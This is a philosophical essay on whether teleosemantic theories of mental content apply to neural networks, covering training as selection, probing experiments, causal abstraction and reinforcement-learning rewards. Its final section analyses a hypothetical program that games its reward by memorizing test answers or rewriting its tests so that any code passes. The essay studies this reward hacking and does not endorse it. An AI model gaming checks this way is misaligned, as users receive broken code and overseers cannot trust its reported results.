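An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, which determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The units' values for a particular input are called activations. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the network's error and makes those changes.

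Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training meets the requirements of teleosemantics. Patterns of weights that reduce error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do, so a pattern's function depends on how it helped to reduce error. They think the activations represent, rather than the weights. The network would then resemble a frog, in which selection shaped the visual system and the passing signals in that system have content.

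They recognize that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in a useful direction, but they reply that both processes set a goal and a standard for pursuing it normally. This is a reasonable answer about randomness, since neither Millikan's definition of function nor Garson's requires new variants to arise in a particular way.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model's states can have functions concerning the world, even though the model learns mainly by predicting the next word, because keeping track of the world can help it predict text. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to identify from the network's activations whether a square was black, white or empty.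 The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board position, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

Editing these states shows that later parts of the network use them. But the moves completely determine the board, so "this square is black" is true exactly when "the moves so far leave this square black" is true. Choosing between these contents resembles choosing whether the frog represents the fly or the light on its retina. Neander's condition about means favours the board, because the network keeps track of the position by responding to the moves. But her theory also requires the position to have caused the state. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that an indirect causal route may be enough, as when cats cause people to write about cats and the text then affects a network.

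### One network or many?

A more serious objection is that natural selection acts among many organisms, whereas gradient descent alters one network. Gradient descent compares the present weights with slightly different ones, but networks with those other weights don't have to exist, and if they never existed, they can't have lost a competition. If training only strengthens useful connections, it may be closer to Hebb's rule than to the competition between synapses.

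One reply is to look for competing patterns inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that random initial weights supply the variation, and that gradient descent strengthens patterns that reduce error and weakens others. The paper presents this as an analogy with natural selection, but a small example shows how patterns can compete.

Training can leave one connection unchanged because another already produces the correct output. Suppose a network has to output 1, and its output is the sum of two weights. At each step, training changes both weights by a tenth of the remaining error. If the weights are 0.2 and 0, the error is 0.8 and each weight grows by 0.08. But if the first weight is already 1, there is no error and the second weight stays at 0.

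In a larger network, many weights contribute to the same error, so each weight can affect how training changes many others. Garson found this kind of interaction missing in the pile of rocks. It is less clear that training retains anything, since the weights keep changing. But a rat's disposition to press also changes as it grows stronger, and if that counts as retention, there is little reason to exclude a pattern of weights. However, Garson offers his theory for biological functions and not for artefacts, so applying it to networks extends it beyond his own use.

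Reinforcement learning fits his theory better than learning to predict text does. When a network learns from existing text, the text supplies the correct next word, so the network doesn't have to try alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the network produces different answers and receives a reward for each. Answers with higher rewards become more probable, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, some of the other answers it produced become less probable.

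Training also bears on Wu's doubt about how representation begins. In an untrained network, later layers already respond to earlier ones, but in random ways that do nothing useful. Training can shape the states and their uses together. But Wu requires a system to register its errors as errors, and a trained network, like the bacterium that came to swim towards food, may not do this.

### Borrowed functions

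Even if training is selection, people choose what it selects for, so the functions might belong to those people. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss SmartCredit, a fictional program that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. They ask what could make one of the program's states count as applying "high risk" to Lucie. One suggestion, drawn from teleosemantics, is that a state does this if it has the function of producing judgements that guide action.

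For a program, they list three possible sources of that function: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the program, or the purposes of people and program as a combined system. They don't choose among these, though they propose that the best account is the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

If the function comes only from intentions, SmartCredit's states have content the way a fuel gauge's reading does. This lets us say when a score is wrong, but it doesn't explain content in general.

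Garson points out that minds can take part in selection without making its results a matter of opinion. In sexual selection, animals choose their mates, but what a trait was selected for is still a fact about its history. Similarly, programmers choose how to measure error, but they can be mistaken about which states their measure favoured and why.

SmartCredit shows how the intended function and the selected function can differ. The bank wants to know whether Lucie will repay a loan, but training compared the program's scores with the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. If the assessors had unfairly marked down people from Lucie's neighbourhood, training would have favoured states that reproduced the unfairness. Lucie's 550 could then be a true prediction of what an assessor would have said, even though it is false as a judgement of her creditworthiness.

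### Testing what a network's state represents

To apply either standard, researchers must first find out how the network uses its states. Landau and Keren warn that similar activations in different networks don't show what the activations represent. They cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance matches, which become more common as networks grow, and found that many reported similarities disappeared.

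Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a more direct test in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their task uses two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm can solve it in three steps.

1. Set B1 to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 if it doesn't.
2. Set B2 in the same way for the second pair.
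3. Answer "yes" if B1 equals B2.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if researchers can translate the network's activations into these variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In an earlier experiment on this task, no group of individual units corresponded to B1 or B2. But the researchers found the variables when they rotated the coordinates of a layer, so that each new coordinate combined the activations of several units.

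Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents a property in a given task if the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. To test for use, an experimenter can show the network two matching pairs and change the state corresponding to B2 from 1 to 0. If the network relies on that state, it will wrongly answer "no".

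Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose one odd pair of different items puts the network into the state it normally enters for matching items, and it gives the wrong answer. We could say that the state means "matching" and the network has misrepresented the pair, which seems natural, or that the state means "matching, or this odd pair", which fits the network's behaviour exactly and leaves no error. This is the disjunction problem again, and it arises even though we can inspect every connection in the network.

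Geiger and colleagues consider some reasons to prefer the simpler description. A larger system may correct the answer as an error, or the simpler algorithm may better predict the network's behaviour in new cases. Teleosemantics can add a reason based on the network's training history. If training favoured the state because it occurred with matching pairs, and treating the odd pair as matching never helped, then the state's content is "matching".

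Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if researchers may use translations of any complexity. So a successful intervention is weak evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm if the translation is too contrived. Geiger and colleagues recommend testing new inputs. If the network succeeds with shapes and faces but fails with arrows, B2 corresponds at most to matching among the familiar items.

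### Where reward enters the program

The test applies to states inside a network, but the reward signal may not be one of them. In a basic kind of reinforcement learning called policy-gradient training, the network assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in a situation s. The program picks an action according to these probabilities, receives a reward r, and changes the weights by

α × r × ∇ log π(a | s).

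Here α is the learning rate, and the last part, the gradient, is the direction of weight change that most quickly increases the logarithm of the action's probability. The reward determines how far the weights move in that direction.

Suppose a single weight w determines the choice between answers A and B, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). When w is 0, each answer has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of A's log probability is also 0.5. If the program chooses A with α = 1 and r = 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to about 0.62. If r is 2 instead, the probability rises to about 0.73. The consumer of r is the update rule, which changes the network afterwards, and the network never has to receive r as an input.

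This affects what r could represent on Millikan's theory. Suppose someone adds 10 to every reward. At a probability of 0.5, this adds 5 to the change in w whenever the program chooses A and subtracts 5 whenever it chooses B, so on average it makes no difference. The average is also unaffected at any other probability, although the individual changes become more erratic. The update rule requires r to be higher after better actions, by the right amount. So r could represent how much better one outcome was than another without representing how good either was on an absolute scale.

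Many programs also contain a critic, a network that learns to predict reward. The critic outputs a value estimate, V, and the update rule uses the reward prediction error, r − V, in place of r, so Shea's account applies here. Experimenters can also test the critic's output in the way Geiger and colleagues propose.

A game-playing program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Its critic, which predicts reward, might give a position a value of 0.8 even though the program wins from there only 20 per cent of the time. If high values usually go with wins, the critic's output carries information about winning. An experimenter could show that the program uses this information by changing the 0.8 to 0.2. After a win, the reward minus the value would then be 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the program would reinforce the winning move four times as strongly. The critic's original estimate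 was false because the average reward from that position was 0.2, not 0.8.

No such test inside the network could find r if r is never an input. The network may contain states that predict r, but these are value estimates. When training ends, the update rule stops running, so r no longer has a consumer, though the network keeps the dispositions that r reinforced.

### A program that rewrites its tests

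Suppose a user asks a program for code that sorts lists. A scoring script runs the code on ten lists and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes. The program can earn that reward by writing code that works, by writing code that recognizes the ten lists and returns memorized answers, or by rewriting the tests so that any code passes. The table shows whether a reward of 1 is true under three possible contents.

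| What the program does | "The tests in the file passed" | "The code sorts the ten original lists" | "The code sorts lists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes working code | true | true | true |
| Memorizes the ten answers | true | true | false |
| Rewrites the tests | true | false | false |

If r represents only that the tests now in the file passed, then rewriting those tests produces no false signal. But the tests' passing is like the local magnetic field in Dretske's bacteria example. The script checks whether the tests pass as a means of checking the code, so Neander's condition about means favours a content about the code. The most likely such content is that the code sorts the ten original lists, since the script can respond only to what the code does with those lists.

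On Millikan's theory, r means that the code sorts lists, because the update rule's function is to produce programs that do what users ask, and r helps it do this when the code really works. So on both theories the reward for rewriting the tests is false, as with the electrode, but the theories differ on the reward for memorizing the answers, as with the sweetener.

These results depend on the functions of the script and the update rule, which come from the programmers. One programmer's intentions need not be the only source of those functions. If programmers keep copying scoring methods because they have produced working code, the methods also have a history of selection, as Millikan's can openers do.

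Training strengthened the habit of rewriting tests because it led to a reward of 1, so on Garson's theory the habit has a different function, which is to obtain that reward. A program that rewrites its tests isn't malfunctioning in this respect. If it has a critic, the critic's estimate of r might rise from 0.3 to 0.95 when the program opens the test file. That estimate may be perfectly accurate even though the score it predicts is false about the code.

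More training won't give the score a new function that makes it true. The update rule changes the network's weights but not the scoring script, so nothing has selected the script for rewarding rewritten tests. This is less certain in animals, because experience may also change the system that produces the reward signal. If it does, and some changes last longer than others because of what they make the signal respond to, then on Garson's theory the signal could acquire a new function.
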